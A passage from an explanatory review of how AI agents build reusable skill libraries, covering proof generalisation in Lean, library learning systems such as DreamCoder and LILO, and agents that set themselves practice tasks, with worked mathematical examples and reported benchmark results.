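Step 3 matters for a theorem such as "if two sets have 2 elements each, their union has at most 4". Changing only the 2s would break the proof, because the 4 is their sum. The algorithm detects this dependence and returns the bound m + n for sets with m and n elements. Step 4 matters for the theorem that there are 3³ functions from a set of 3 elements to another set of 3 elements. The algorithm first replaces the four 3s with unrelated placeholders. The type checker then reduces these to two, giving the general theorem that there are nᵐ functions from a set of m elements to a set of n elements.

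Lean checks the final proof, so the algorithm never returns a false theorem. If it can't complete the proof, it returns an error. But a true theorem can still be useless. One common proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that every odd number has the form 2r − 1. A naive generaliser would turn this fact into an assumption and conclude that √n is irrational for every n > 1 such that all non-multiples of n have the form nr − 1. That theorem is correct, but 2 is the only number that satisfies the condition.

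A mathematician would notice that the proof needs the fact about odd numbers only to show that if 2 divides a², it also divides a. Assuming instead that n divides a whenever it divides a² gives a theorem that covers 6 and 10 as well as the primes. This property holds exactly when no square greater than 1 divides n, but as Gandhi and colleagues point out, their algorithm cannot discover that.

The result also depends on which proof the algorithm receives. A proof based on the primality of 2 leads to a theorem about primes. Another proof shows that a² and 2b² can't be equal because 2 appears as a factor an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b². This argument generalises to every n that isn't a perfect square. An agent that keeps only the first proof it finds could therefore miss a better generalisation.

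A proof of a special case sometimes obscures the step that needs generalising. Gandhi and colleagues discuss an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that 2^(m − 1) leaves remainder 1 on division by m, where m = (4ᵖ − 1)/3 and p is a prime greater than 3. For p = 5, m is 341. Since 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 = 3 · 341, the number 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, and so does 2³⁴⁰, because 340 is a multiple of 10. Most of this argument carries over to other primes, but the last step is the calculation 340 = 34 · 10. For a general p, that step requires a proof that 2p divides m − 1, and the calculation doesn't show how to prove it.

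The algorithm can generalise operations as well as numbers. From a proof that a + b = a + c implies b = c for integers, it can generalise the addition, the zero and the minus sign together to produce a theorem about any set with an associative operation, a left identity and left inverses. This resembles concept extraction, since the algorithm identifies the properties the proof relies on without having the abstract concept in advance.

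Gandhi and colleagues don't expect generalization algorithms to help much with Mathlib, whose contributors already state theorems as generally as possible. The solutions an agent saves are usually much narrower, so they may benefit more.

### Asking a model to rewrite

A language model can attempt rewritings that no proof-based algorithm could produce. It can find a new proof, as the inequality for n numbers requires, and choose which constant to vary. It can also generalise a Python function that has no proof. But prompting a model doesn't guarantee that the result is correct.

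In one worked example from LEGO-Prover's rewriting prompt, the seed states that n mod 3 (the remainder when n is divided by 3) is always 0, 1 or 2. The rewritten lemma replaces 3 with d and states that n mod d lies between 0 and d − 1, provided that d > 0. This parameterisation is sound, and it adds a condition that the seed didn't need because 3 is positive.

The paper then shows a model's output for another seed, the rule that a/b = c/d implies ad = bc. The model adds two variables, x = a/b and y = c/d, and concludes that xd = yb. This lemma, whose name ends in "generalized", is false, and Isabelle would reject it. For example, if a = b = 1 and c = d = 2, then x = y = 1, but xd = 2 and yb = 1. The lemma also has more assumptions than the seed, so even a correct conclusion might not have made it more general.

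Gandhi and colleagues call a generaliser "safe" if its results are guaranteed to be true and "risky" otherwise. They note that tools built on language models are often risky. Adding a proof checker makes the combined system safe in this sense, although every rejected attempt still uses computation.

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a more structured procedure for generalising Lean programs and the theorems about them. One seed is a program that sorts integers by their last digit, with a proof that it is correct. The agent first splits the program into functions, including one that inserts a number into a list according to its last digit. It then replaces "last digit" with an arbitrary key, so the same function could insert names by length or events by date. The elements can now be of any type, as long as their keys can be ordered.

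The agent generalises the theorems along with the code. It extracts useful intermediate facts from the long correctness proof and states them as separate theorems. One example is that insertion by last digit keeps every existing element and adds only the new one. The agent restates this theorem for insertion by any key and repairs the proof. VeriBase accepts generalised code only if putting the original types and operations back recovers the original behaviour, and Lean checks that the program still meets its specification.

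To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 100 competitive programming tasks, each requiring a program and a proof that it was correct. The agent solved 85 with the full library and 71 with generalisation switched off, barely more than the 69 it solved without a library. The 14-task drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But without the stage that filters generalised skills and merges overlapping ones, the agent solved only 65 tasks, fewer than with no library.

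When skills are written instructions, a model can extract concepts without any formal language. In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), each agent solves its task and then reflects on whether its reasoning contained a reusable technique. If so, it writes down, step by step, when and how to apply it. This can capture advice that would be hard to state as a lemma or function, such as how to approach a research question. But the method doesn't require a test or other outside check of the advice, so a mistaken lesson could be passed on with the good ones.

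### How a rewriting goes wrong

The simplest error is dropping a condition. Without x > 0, the parameterised inequality x + a/x ≥ 2√a fails at x = −1, where the left side is negative. The variant x + 1/(2x) ≥ 3/2 holds for x ≥ 1 but not for all positive x. A rewritten inequality may also need a condition that the seed did not. For example, u² + v² ≥ 2uv holds for all real numbers, but its three-variable counterpart, u³ + v³ + w³ ≥ 3uvw, fails when u = −1 and the others are 0.

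A pattern can also fail after many successful cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. An agent could verify any of these cases, for example by checking that 97, the value for n = 7, has no divisors other than 1 and itself. A model might then replace 7 with a variable and propose that the formula always gives a prime. But for n = 40 the value is 40 · 41 + 41 = 41², which isn't prime. The model could have noticed that the proof for n = 7 doesn't support the general claim, because it is a calculation about 97 and doesn't use the formula.

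Dimension extension can fail just as late. For positive numbers a, b and c,

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

A more general version arranges n positive numbers in a circle and divides each one by the sum of the next two. The results always add up to at least n/2 for every n from 3 to 13, but not for n = 14, so an agent that tested only small values of n would never discover that the bound can fail.

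Complexity scaling can also produce harder variants that are true but useless, because later tasks may never need them. For example, the bound of 3/2 helps only with problems where x is at least 1 and the bound of √2 isn't enough.

A true generalisation can still be too general to be useful. To apply u² + v² ≥ 2uv to the seed, an agent has to think of setting u = √x and v = √(1/(2x)), whereas the parameterised lemma only needs a = 1/2. The even more general lemma t² ≥ 0 implies the seed when t = √x − √(1/(2x)). But choosing that t and multiplying out is the seed's original proof, so storing t² ≥ 0 would save almost no work.

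Algorithms can over-generalise as well. Bézout's theorem states that for integers x and y, with y not 0, there are integers h and k such that hx + ky is the greatest common divisor of x and y. Mathematicians usually generalise it to Euclidean domains, systems in which division with remainder works much as it does for integers. When Gandhi and colleagues ran their algorithm on a proof of the theorem, it returned a weaker and more artificial structure with 16 laws. Anyone applying the result would have to prove that all 16 hold, and the researchers call the list "not 100% natural".

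*DreamProver* (2026), a Lean prover that builds its own lemma library, limits generality in its prompt, which instructs the model to propose "general and reusable" theorems but forbids general types. A lemma about real numbers should therefore remain about real numbers instead of covering every system with similar laws. The number of variables must also match that of the theorems the model started from, which rules out most dimension extension. These limits probably make the lemmas easier to apply to similar problems, but also exclude results like the inequality for n numbers.

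Gandhi and colleagues suggest choosing the level of generality by starting from two proofs instead of one. For example, Bézout's theorem holds for both integers and polynomials, and the narrowest natural statement that covers both might well be the one about Euclidean domains.

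## What is gained by comparing many solutions before generalising?

An agent that generalises from a single solution has to guess which parts of it will be useful again. With several solutions, it can store only what they have in common. Programmers do this when they move repeated lines of code into a function. Researchers call the automated version library learning, and they worked out its main ideas before language models could write much code.

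### The most specific pattern that covers two expressions

The basic operation is anti-unification, which Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds described around 1970. It takes two expressions and returns the most specific pattern that covers both, usually called the "least general generalization" (*Anti-unification and Generalization*, a 2023 survey). For example, 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 produce the pattern X + 1 (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, *babble*, 2022). The pattern X + Y also covers both, but it is too general, since Y would always be 1. The pattern 3 + X is too specific because it matches only the second expression.

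The algorithm compares the two expressions from the outside in. Where both have the same operation, it keeps the operation and compares its arguments. Where they differ, it inserts a variable and records the pair of values that the variable replaced. If the same pair appears again, it reuses that variable.

Suppose a library contains two inequalities for positive x: x + 9/x ≥ 6 and x + 4/x ≥ 4. They differ in two places, where the pairs are (9, 4) and (6, 4). These pairs aren't the same, so anti-unification introduces two variables and returns

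x + A/x ≥ B

This covers both inequalities, but it isn't true in general. With A = 9 and B = 7, it fails at x = 3, where the left side is 6. If the agent had written the right sides as 2√9 and 2√4, the pair (9, 4) would have appeared twice, and the result would have been x + A/x ≥ 2√A, the parameterised lemma that the previous section derived from a single proof.

Anti-unification therefore depends on how the solutions are written. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by giving their tool, babble, a list of equations that hold in the domain, such as one stating that any figure equals itself scaled by 1. The tool builds a compact graph of all the equivalent ways to write each program and anti-unifies those. On three small drawing programs totalling 196 symbols, comparing the text alone shortened them to 81 symbols, including the new function. With the scaling equation, babble shortened them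 to 72, because it could treat an unscaled hexagon as a special case of a scaled polygon.

### Counting what a skill saves

Most programs have something in common, so a library learner also needs a rule for choosing which patterns to keep. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, choose the library that minimises

length of the library + total length of all programs, written with the library

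DreamCoder measures length by probability, so a common operation counts as shorter than a rare one, but the same principle applies to a simple token count. Suppose a 12-token fragment appears in several programs. Storing it as a function takes 14 tokens, 12 for the fragment and 2 for the name and other overhead, and each call takes 3.

| Uses | Tokens without the function | Tokens with the function | Saving |
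|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 + 3 = 17 | −5 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 + 6 = 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 14 + 15 = 29 | 31 |

Storing the function saves 9n − 14 tokens if it is used n times. If only one program uses it, storing it adds 5 tokens, so this rule would never do so. The same holds for any other fragment, because its definition has to contain the fragment and the call adds more tokens. If the rule didn't count the length of the library, it would favour storing every solution whole and replacing each program with a single call.

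One weakness of the rule is that it values a skill by its length and not by how hard it was to find. An agent might need thousands of attempts to prove a lemma of 12 tokens. If it needs that lemma again, having it in the library saves much more than 9 tokens. The rule would also discard many results that people think worth keeping. *REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 4,000 of the 27,220 theorems in the main library of Metamath, a proof checker, were used only once in other proofs.

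### DreamCoder and the discovery of map

DreamCoder alternates between solving a set of programming tasks and compressing the solutions. It searches through programs in a small formal language, guided by a neural network that it trains along the way, and uses no language model. Each task consists of a few examples, and a program solves the task if it fits them.

In one demonstration, DreamCoder had written one program to double every number in a list and another to subtract one from every number. The starting language had no command for going through a list, so each program included its own code for that. The two programs had no obvious piece in common, so DreamCoder searched about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways to write them, stored in a data structure with a million nodes. One of these revealed a shared piece, known to programmers as `map`, that applies a function to every element of a list. Adding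 `map` to the library made both programs shorter.

Later skills build on earlier ones. In another run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest element, then its nth largest element, and finally to sort it. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version.

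On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Its neural network had also learned, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the library. To isolate the effect of compression, Ellis and colleagues built versions that stored every solution whole, without comparing them. The full system solved more held-out tasks than these versions in every domain. That supports comparing solutions over only saving them, at least when the new tasks come from the same family as the old ones.

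### LILO adds a language model

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of compression with language models. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote solutions to the tasks. Stitch, a compression program that runs at least 1,000 times faster than DreamCoder's, then extracted the shared fragments. A second language model named and described each fragment, using examples of how the solutions used it.

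The naming step was important. In string-editing tasks, Stitch found that many solutions contained the expression "a or e or i or o or u" and stored it as `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex`. Later functions could refer to a consonant as "not `vowel_regex`", which both a person and a language model can interpret.

The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs. The tasks in the second domain are about scenes with coloured shapes, and "search" means a systematic search through possible programs, as in DreamCoder.

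| System | String editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model, unnamed skills | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, named skills | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| LILO (named skills and search) | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

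LILO had the highest average in all three domains. But most of its lead over DreamCoder on string editing came from the language model, which did nearly as well without a library. When Grand and colleagues gave the model a library of unnamed skills, it solved fewer tasks than it did without a library. Naming the skills recovered part of the loss on string editing and most of it on scenes, but none on drawing. The last two rows give the fairest comparison for the library, which adds less than one point in two domains and 11 points in drawing. Even the drawing gain is uncertain, because scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points for LILO).

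LILO's library helped much more when there was no language model. Grand and colleagues froze the final library and ran only the systematic search, without task descriptions. Compared with the starting language alone, the library raised the share of tasks solved from 22.0% to 64.3% for strings, from 29.1% to 92.6% for scenes and from 0.9% to 41.1% for drawings. The library probably helps less with a language model because the model already encodes concepts such as "vowel", which a blind search has to assemble letter by letter.

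### REFACTOR learns from human choices

REFACTOR uses human judgement in place of a length rule. When a mathematician's proof cites a theorem, someone evidently found that theorem worth stating separately. Zhou, Wu and colleagues took such proofs from Metamath, replaced a citation with the cited theorem's full proof, and trained a neural network to find the inserted part. In 19.6% of test cases, the network recovered exactly the theorem the human had used, even though none of those theorems had been targets in training. A simpler method based on compression did so in 1.7% of cases.

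The trained network extracts a theorem from one proof at a time, without comparing solutions. It learned about reusable theorems from the many proofs in its training data, so it falls between the two approaches. This method is possible only where people have already built a large library.

The network also proposed theorems that Metamath lacked. Sixteen of them came from unaltered human proofs, and when the researchers rewrote the library to use these theorems, each appeared an average of 733.5 times. The average is misleading because one theorem accounted for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses and two had none. There were 1,923 new theorems in total, including those from the altered proofs, and the rewritten library used 684 of them.

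The new theorems helped with other proofs. An automatic prover trained on the original library proved 557 of 2,720 test theorems, and one trained on the rewritten library proved 632. Of those 632 proofs, 31% used at least one new theorem. However, the training data differed in two ways, since the rewritten library had both new theorems and shorter versions of the old proofs.

### Librarian refactors ordinary code

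DreamCoder and LILO work in small formal languages. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Python with a system called Librarian. A language model first describes what each program does, and Librarian puts programs with similar descriptions into groups of three. For each group, the model proposes eight ways to move shared code into a library. Librarian discards any proposal that passes fewer tests than the original programs and keeps the remaining one with the shortest total length.

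Length again depends on probability. A second language model estimates how predictable the library is, and how predictable each program is given the library. The researchers preferred this to counting tokens because the shortest code is often unreadable. Four of them compared pairs of refactorings without knowing the scores, and their preferences agreed most closely with the probability measure.

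Librarian shortened collections of 30 programming contest solutions to 53% of their original total length. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of their tests, about 6 percentage points more than before. Each library had about ten functions, and the programs called each function about five times on average.

Yet 38% of the functions were used only once, which the compression rule should have prevented. This is probably because Librarian scores each proposal as a whole, so one with a very useful function and a useless one can still beat the other seven. Librarian also processes only three programs at a time, so it may save a function that no later group uses. Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not correlate with reuse.

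In their one test on new problems, they added Librarian's sampling and ranking to REGAL, an earlier system that also used a language model to refactor programs. With the resulting library, GPT-3.5 solved 69.9% of new drawing tasks, up from 49.3% with REGAL's own library. On tasks about dates, the score rose from 90.2% to 94.7%. These tasks are very simple, but the result suggests that choosing carefully among several possible libraries can help.

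### Comparing written skills

Anti-unification needs expressions with a common syntax, which written instructions don't have. Several systems from 2026 therefore use a language model to identify what a group of tasks or skills has in common.

*OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimisation problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost. A problem about bakeries and a problem about steel can have the same mathematical structure. The system first has a language model remove the setting from each problem and list the variables, constraints and objective. It then clusters the problems by these descriptions. For each problem, an agent tries several solvers, and the system checks the answers against known solutions. Finally, the model writes one skill per cluster, with a workflow based on the successful attempts and a list of pitfalls based on the failures.

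The researchers also tested the obvious alternative, which is to write a separate skill for each problem. Both versions drew on 150 problems.

| Library | Skills | Never used in the tests | Average accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 56.2% |
| One skill per problem | 129 | 81 (62.8%) | 56.9% |
| One skill per cluster | 46 | 7 (15.2%) | 60.4% |

The accuracy is the plain average over five benchmarks. Separate skills hardly improved on having no skills, and on one benchmark, OptiBench, they lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 69.8%. Clustering raised it to 74.7%. The agent used a similar number of skills in both cases, 48 and 39. Clustering mostly removed unneeded skills, which Yang and colleagues argue do harm because the model finds it harder to pick the right skill from many similar ones.

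*SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collection of written skills instead of solved problems. One agent looks for groups of related skills, and another generalises each group. It uses "downward" extraction to take out a small operation that the skills share, and "upward" induction to describe the overall pattern they follow. For example, household skills for heating an egg and washing a mug might share the operation of finding an object and follow the pattern "find it, change it, put it away". The system also composes new skills from these parts during the tests and adds those that succeed.

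Averaged over four language models and three simulated environments, SkillPyramid scored 73.7. An agent with the same starting skills in an unorganised list scored 65.8, and one without skills scored 53.4. But an experiment with one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, suggests that reorganising the skills contributed little. When the researchers stopped new skills from entering the pyramid, the score in the household environment fell from 81.4 to 76.4, almost the same as the 75.7 with the unorganised list. In the simulated science environment, it fell from 76.3 to 73.7, compared with 71.6 for the list.

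The existing skills were still useful for writing new ones. When the agent had to write skills without consulting the pyramid, its household score dropped to 64.3, below the 66.4 it scored with no skills.

*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats building a skill library as three abilities that a language model can learn: creating a skill from one attempt at a task, merging two similar skills, and improving a skill after using it. The system repeatedly merges the two most similar skills in the library until no pair is similar enough. To train the merging ability, the researchers kept only examples in which the merged skill clearly outperformed the two originals on the tasks they came from. This guards against a common failure, in which the merged skill is too general to help with any task.

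The evidence for merging is mixed. In one experiment, merging raised a small model's score from 73.8 to 77.5 on simulated customer service and from 58.5 to 59.0 on programming problems. In the paper's main results, the same model scored higher on customer service with the merged library than with no skills (81.0 against 79.5), but lower on programming (54.7 against 56.6). The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ. A larger model did slightly worse on both benchmarks with the merged library than with no skills.

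The best scores came from versions that repeatedly adapted a skill to the task at hand, which is the opposite of generalising. The researchers attribute the weak programming results to building the library from 500 randomly chosen problems, which may have had too little in common with the test. If so, the merged skills described patterns that recurred in those problems rather than in the test.

### Waiting for a second example or guessing

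An agent can compare solutions only once it has at least two related ones and can recognise that they are related. It can rewrite a single seed in one of LEGO-Prover's four directions from the first solution onwards, but it then has to guess what will recur.

The earlier token counts show how good that guess has to be. Suppose the agent has used the 12-token fragment once and expects to use it at most once more, with probability p. Storing it now saves 4 tokens if the agent uses it again and wastes 5 if it doesn't. The expected saving is 4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5, which is positive only if p is greater than 5/9. An agent that waits for the second use before storing anything avoids this risk, but has to work out the fragment twice.

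Waiting until several programs share code also makes the resulting function easier to check. If a system only moves the shared code into a function, the programs should behave as before, and the system can rerun their existing tests to confirm this. A rewritten skill is a new claim, so it needs its own proof or tests.

However, comparison can find only what the solutions already contain. Anti-unification can't derive the AM-GM inequality for n numbers from examples of the form x + a/x ≥ 2√a, however many it compares, because every example has exactly two terms. That generalisation requires a rewriting such as dimension extension, and a new proof.

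OptSkills combines the two approaches. If none of its skills fits a problem and at least one attempt at solving it succeeds, OptSkills writes a skill from that problem alone, then revises the skill when similar problems arrive. After it processed a new set of combinatorial problems this way, its library grew from 46 skills to 93, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 68.6% to 72.8%. Accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points on problem types covered by the new set and by 1.5 points on the others.

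## How do agents grow a library by setting themselves practice tasks?

An agent can produce new solutions by inventing tasks, attempting them in a simulator or with software tools, and storing what worked. Rewriting a skill and comparing several solutions, by contrast, start from work the agent has already done.

### Voyager's loop

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, set the pattern for LLM agents. Minecraft players start with almost nothing and have to make simple tools before they can make better ones, so the order of tasks matters. Voyager's automatic curriculum module prompted a language model to choose each task, and the model then wrote a program to carry it out. If the program failed, the model revised it using the error messages and the state of the game, for up to four rounds. Once the model judged the task complete, Voyager saved the program in its library with a description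 and could later retrieve it by embedding similarity.

The agent made up the tasks and wrote the programs, but it started with more than the game's most basic actions. *OPENKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager's developers supplied several routines. One of these, `mineBlock`, mines and collects a given number of blocks from up to 32 blocks away.

### The simplest problem the agent can't yet solve

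An invented task adds nothing to the library if the agent can already do it, or if the task is so hard that no attempt will pass the check.

Yuan and colleagues ran into both problems when they rebuilt two earlier systems for their Minecraft experiments. Voyager always begins with the same built-in task. Without the ready-made routines, the agent could fail this task repeatedly, so the researchers let the curriculum take over after five failures. The other system, Echo, invents tasks by analogy with its past successes. It kept swapping one material for another of the same grade until the researchers required each new task to go beyond the one it was based on.

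The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a general rule for choosing tasks long before LLM agents existed. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that keeps searching for the simplest problem it can't yet solve. At each step it looks for a pair, made up of a new task and a change to its own problem solver. It accepts the first pair for which it can demonstrate three things:

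1. The old solver can't solve the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still solve every earlier task.

"Simplest" here means fastest to find, including the time needed to invent the task, solve it and demonstrate all three points. Very hard tasks aren't chosen because the search reaches an easier pair sooner. Trivial tasks stop qualifying as the solver learns. For example, copying an input to the output counts as a new skill at the beginning, but not once the solver can copy any input. A task may also be to reach an old solution using less time or memory. For such tasks, Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum gain, so that the program can't go on making tiny improvements.

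Suppose an agent's library contains only `distance_2d`. Finding the distance from (0, 0) to (5, 12) would be too easy as a practice task, because the function already returns 13. Finding the shortest round trip through 1,000 towns would be too hard. The agent could write a program that finds a fairly short route, but it would have no simple way to confirm that no shorter one exists. Finding the closest pair among ten points would be about right, since the agent only has to compute 45 distances and pick the smallest.

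It can be hard to tell whether a task is really new, because the agent may be able to solve it by combining skills it already has. The library has no function for distance in three dimensions, but the agent can find the distance from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 12) by calling `distance_2d(0, 0, 3, 4)`, which returns 5, and then `distance_2d(0, 0, 5, 12)`, which returns the correct answer, 13. This is why PowerPlay has to spend part of its time demonstrating that the old solver fails on each new task.

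The rule ensures that each task is new, but not that it is useful. Schmidhuber calls it a "biologically inspired hope" that skills learned this way will help with problems set by others, as a child's play might.

### How current agents look for gaps

LLM agents usually rely on the model's judgement where PowerPlay requires a demonstration. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that practises in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Before each task, a "curriculum agent" reads the descriptions of the stored skills, an index of knowledge pages (notes on SUMO and on traffic in general) and the record of failed attempts. It then identifies a gap and proposes a task to fill it. It is instructed to propose tasks that are new but achievable, varied in subject, useful in practice and gradually harder. Without variety, an agent could keep succeeding at the same narrow kind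 of task.

At one point, for example, the library contained several ways to use traffic counts to estimate where trips start and end. They all took the counters' positions as given, so the curriculum agent set the task of deciding where to put the counters.

SimSkill doesn't test whether the agent could already solve a proposed task without a new skill, so the library may lack a skill for something the agent or the simulator can already do. In one case, the curriculum agent found nothing in the library about bike sharing and inferred that the simulator, SUMO, lacked a feature needed to simulate it. The agent made three attempts based on versions of this idea, and each time a separate critic showed that SUMO could do what the agent had called impossible.

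That task produced no skill, but the agent saved a knowledge page on what SUMO supports. It also concluded that SUMO might still support a topic missing from its notes, and began checking the documentation before setting tasks on such topics. This lesson lasted only until the session ended, because SimSkill can't rewrite its own instructions.

*SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps by recording how the agent uses its tools. It begins with supplied tasks, including 90 from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps with hundreds of functions that an agent can call. The model GLM-4.6 attempts each task four times, and the system extracts skills from the successful runs. It then checks the record for functions that often fail or that the agent has never called, and sends the agent to explore them.

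SkillX writes new tasks only after this exploration, basing them on what the agent did. This probably produces fewer impossible tasks, since the agent has already carried out the actions involved. Guided exploration also led to more new skills than random exploration, which kept rediscovering old ones. However, usage records can't reveal every gap, because an agent might call each function correctly and still not know how to combine them.

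A system can also discard repetitive attempts after they finish. In *SkillHarness* (2026), a computer-use agent sets its own exploration goals, and the system keeps a run only if it adds new knowledge to the library.

### From an attempt to a stored skill

When SimSkill attempts a task, one agent writes and runs scripts in SUMO, fixing errors up to five times. The critic then checks whether the result does what the task asked, and can send it back up to twice. In one task, the agent built a traffic-light controller that plans ahead using predicted arrivals. The critic rejected the first attempt, partly because the agent had tested the controller with only one setting, a minimum green light of eight seconds. The agent fixed this in its second attempt and found no clear advantage to planning ahead. It still saved a skill, because its procedure for building and testing such controllers could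 be useful again.

Practice can also expose faults in older skills. While working out vehicle routes from GPS data, the agent reused a skill for downloading street maps and found that it failed for areas with negative longitudes, which include all of the Americas. It corrected the old skill and saved the new one.

Liu and colleagues ran this loop for about 80 hours with the model Claude Opus 5. The agent was given the simulator, its software, instructions, 5 skills and 10 knowledge pages. It invented the tasks itself and expanded the library to 150 skills and 153 pages.

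Yuan and colleagues' system, OpenKAGE, has no separate curriculum. Three agents play in separate copies of a Minecraft world, and each sets itself a goal every morning. They are given three long-term aims (survive, explore and build) and a set of basic actions, such as walking to a place or digging up one block. At the end of each day, each agent turns programs that worked into functions, which the other two can call from the next morning. For example, one agent wrote `staircaseClimbToSurface` on day 2, and all three were using it from day 3.

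OpenKAGE's instructions tell agents to count a function as a skill only if it could still run with different arguments. A program that digs at one fixed location belongs in the agent's private notes, while a function that takes the location as an input can go into the library. In effect, OpenKAGE tells its agents to parameterise a skill before storing it, whereas LEGO-Prover parameterises skills after they are stored.

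But this is only an instruction to the model. The software checks that the function's name matches its signature, but doesn't check that the function works with other inputs. The model may also combine several successful programs into one function and store it without running it.

### Practising without a supplied verifier

A simulator can at least show an agent whether its program ran and what it produced. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a task, an environment to work in and access to the web, but no rewards, tests or example solutions. It searches documentation, code and papers for ways to do the task, and writes one to four skills. It also looks for facts that a correct answer would have to match, and a separate session of the model turns these into tests. A test might check that the output has the same number of rows as a well-known public dataset, or that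 a file has the documented format.

The agent then attempts the task with its draft skills, runs the tests and revises the skills, for up to three rounds. If a failure seems to come from missing knowledge rather than a bug, the agent searches the web again.

In OpenSkill, the agent practises on the task it is given and invents only the tests, although the paper describes this as practice on "virtual tasks". The agent also writes a separate set of skills for each task. Unlike SimSkill, OpenSkill must therefore be given new tasks to produce more skills.

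On SkillsBench, a collection of tasks from 11 fields, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without skills and 43.6% with OpenSkill, close to the 44.5% it reached with human-written skills. The best competing automatic method scored 34.7%. OpenSkill searched the web and none of the competing methods did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

An experiment on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, separates the two parts:

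| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 81.6% |
| Skills written without web search or tests | 74.5% |
| Skills written with web search only | 80.6% |
| Skills revised with self-made tests only | 80.8% |
| Skills written with both | 82.7% |

Search and practice each improved the skills, but mostly by making up for the harm caused by writing skills without either. With both, the agent did only slightly better than with no skills. Allowing up to ten rounds of revision instead of three lowered the score to 78.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, in which the skills come to fit the self-made tests instead of the task. In a separate comparison, those tests agreed with the benchmark's hidden tests in only 60.7% of cases.

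### What practice adds to performance

Liu and colleagues tested SimSkill's finished library on two sets of 40 traffic-simulation tasks that the agent hadn't practised on. They compared SimSkill with Claude Code, the general-purpose agent software it runs on. The table shows how many tasks in the easier set two models solved.

| Setup | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 34 | 13 |
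| SimSkill with an empty library | 34 | 16 |
| SimSkill with knowledge pages only | 35 | 19 |
| SimSkill with skills only | 37 | 20 |
| SimSkill with both | 38 | 23 |

Qwen3.7-Max improved the most in the study, from 13 tasks to 23, or 25 percentage points. Three of the ten extra tasks came from SimSkill's loop of attempts and criticism, which helped even when the library was empty. Adding only skills to the loop gained four more tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

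On the harder set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from solving 19 tasks to 27, and Qwen3.7-Max from none to two. A third model, GLM-5.2, didn't benefit on either set and solved one fewer task on the easier one. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models are worse than others at following long instructions and using what they retrieve.

SimSkill's effect on cost varied by model. On the easier set, it raised the median cost of a task from $0.49 to $0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen3.7-Max. Claude Code alone often solved the easiest tasks for less money because it didn't search a library or consult a critic. For GLM-5.2, however, SimSkill cut the median cost by about 31%. These figures exclude the cost of the 80 hours of practice.

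This experiment can't show that an agent improved itself, because Claude Opus 5 built the library and the researchers tested it only with other models. Some of the gain may come from what Opus 5 already knew about traffic simulation and wrote into the library. To measure the effect of practice, the researchers could have tested Opus 5 with and without its own library, or compared the library with notes that Opus 5 wrote without practising.

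SkillX tests this more directly, because GLM-4.6 used the library it had built, and the researchers ran the system with and without invented tasks. On AppWorld, the model solved 60.3% of test tasks without a library. Skills from the supplied tasks raised this to 64.3% at best, and adding invented tasks brought it to 64.9%. On BFCL-v3, a test of tool use, the best score was slightly lower with invented tasks, at 78.8% compared with 79.5% without them.

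The invented tasks seem more useful when the agent gets several attempts at a task. With them, the share of AppWorld tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 85.7% to 88.7%. In Wang and colleagues' results, nearly all the gain in average success came from the supplied tasks, though they call expansion through invented tasks crucial when training tasks are scarce.

In OpenKAGE, the agents' own practice helped them survive, but its effect on progress varied. Yuan and colleagues compared agents that had the full system with agents that set their own goals but had no memory, nightly reflection or skills. After 30 days in the game, agents with the full system had fewer deaths on all four models tested. On the default model, 24 of 30 agents with the full system made diamond tools, compared with 16 without it. Six also obtained obsidian, a later milestone that no agent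 without the full system reached.

With two other models, however, fewer agents made diamond tools when they had the full system. The number fell from 29 to 13 with hy4-preview and from 15 to 10 with Kimi-K3. The researchers didn't test the skill library separately from the written lessons, so either could have caused the gains or the losses.

OpenKAGE also did much better than the rebuilt version of Voyager, which lacked the ready-made routines and got only one of its 30 agents to diamond tools. The result shows that Voyager's method works poorly when it has to start from basic actions, not that the original system performed this badly.

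### Practice that trains the weights

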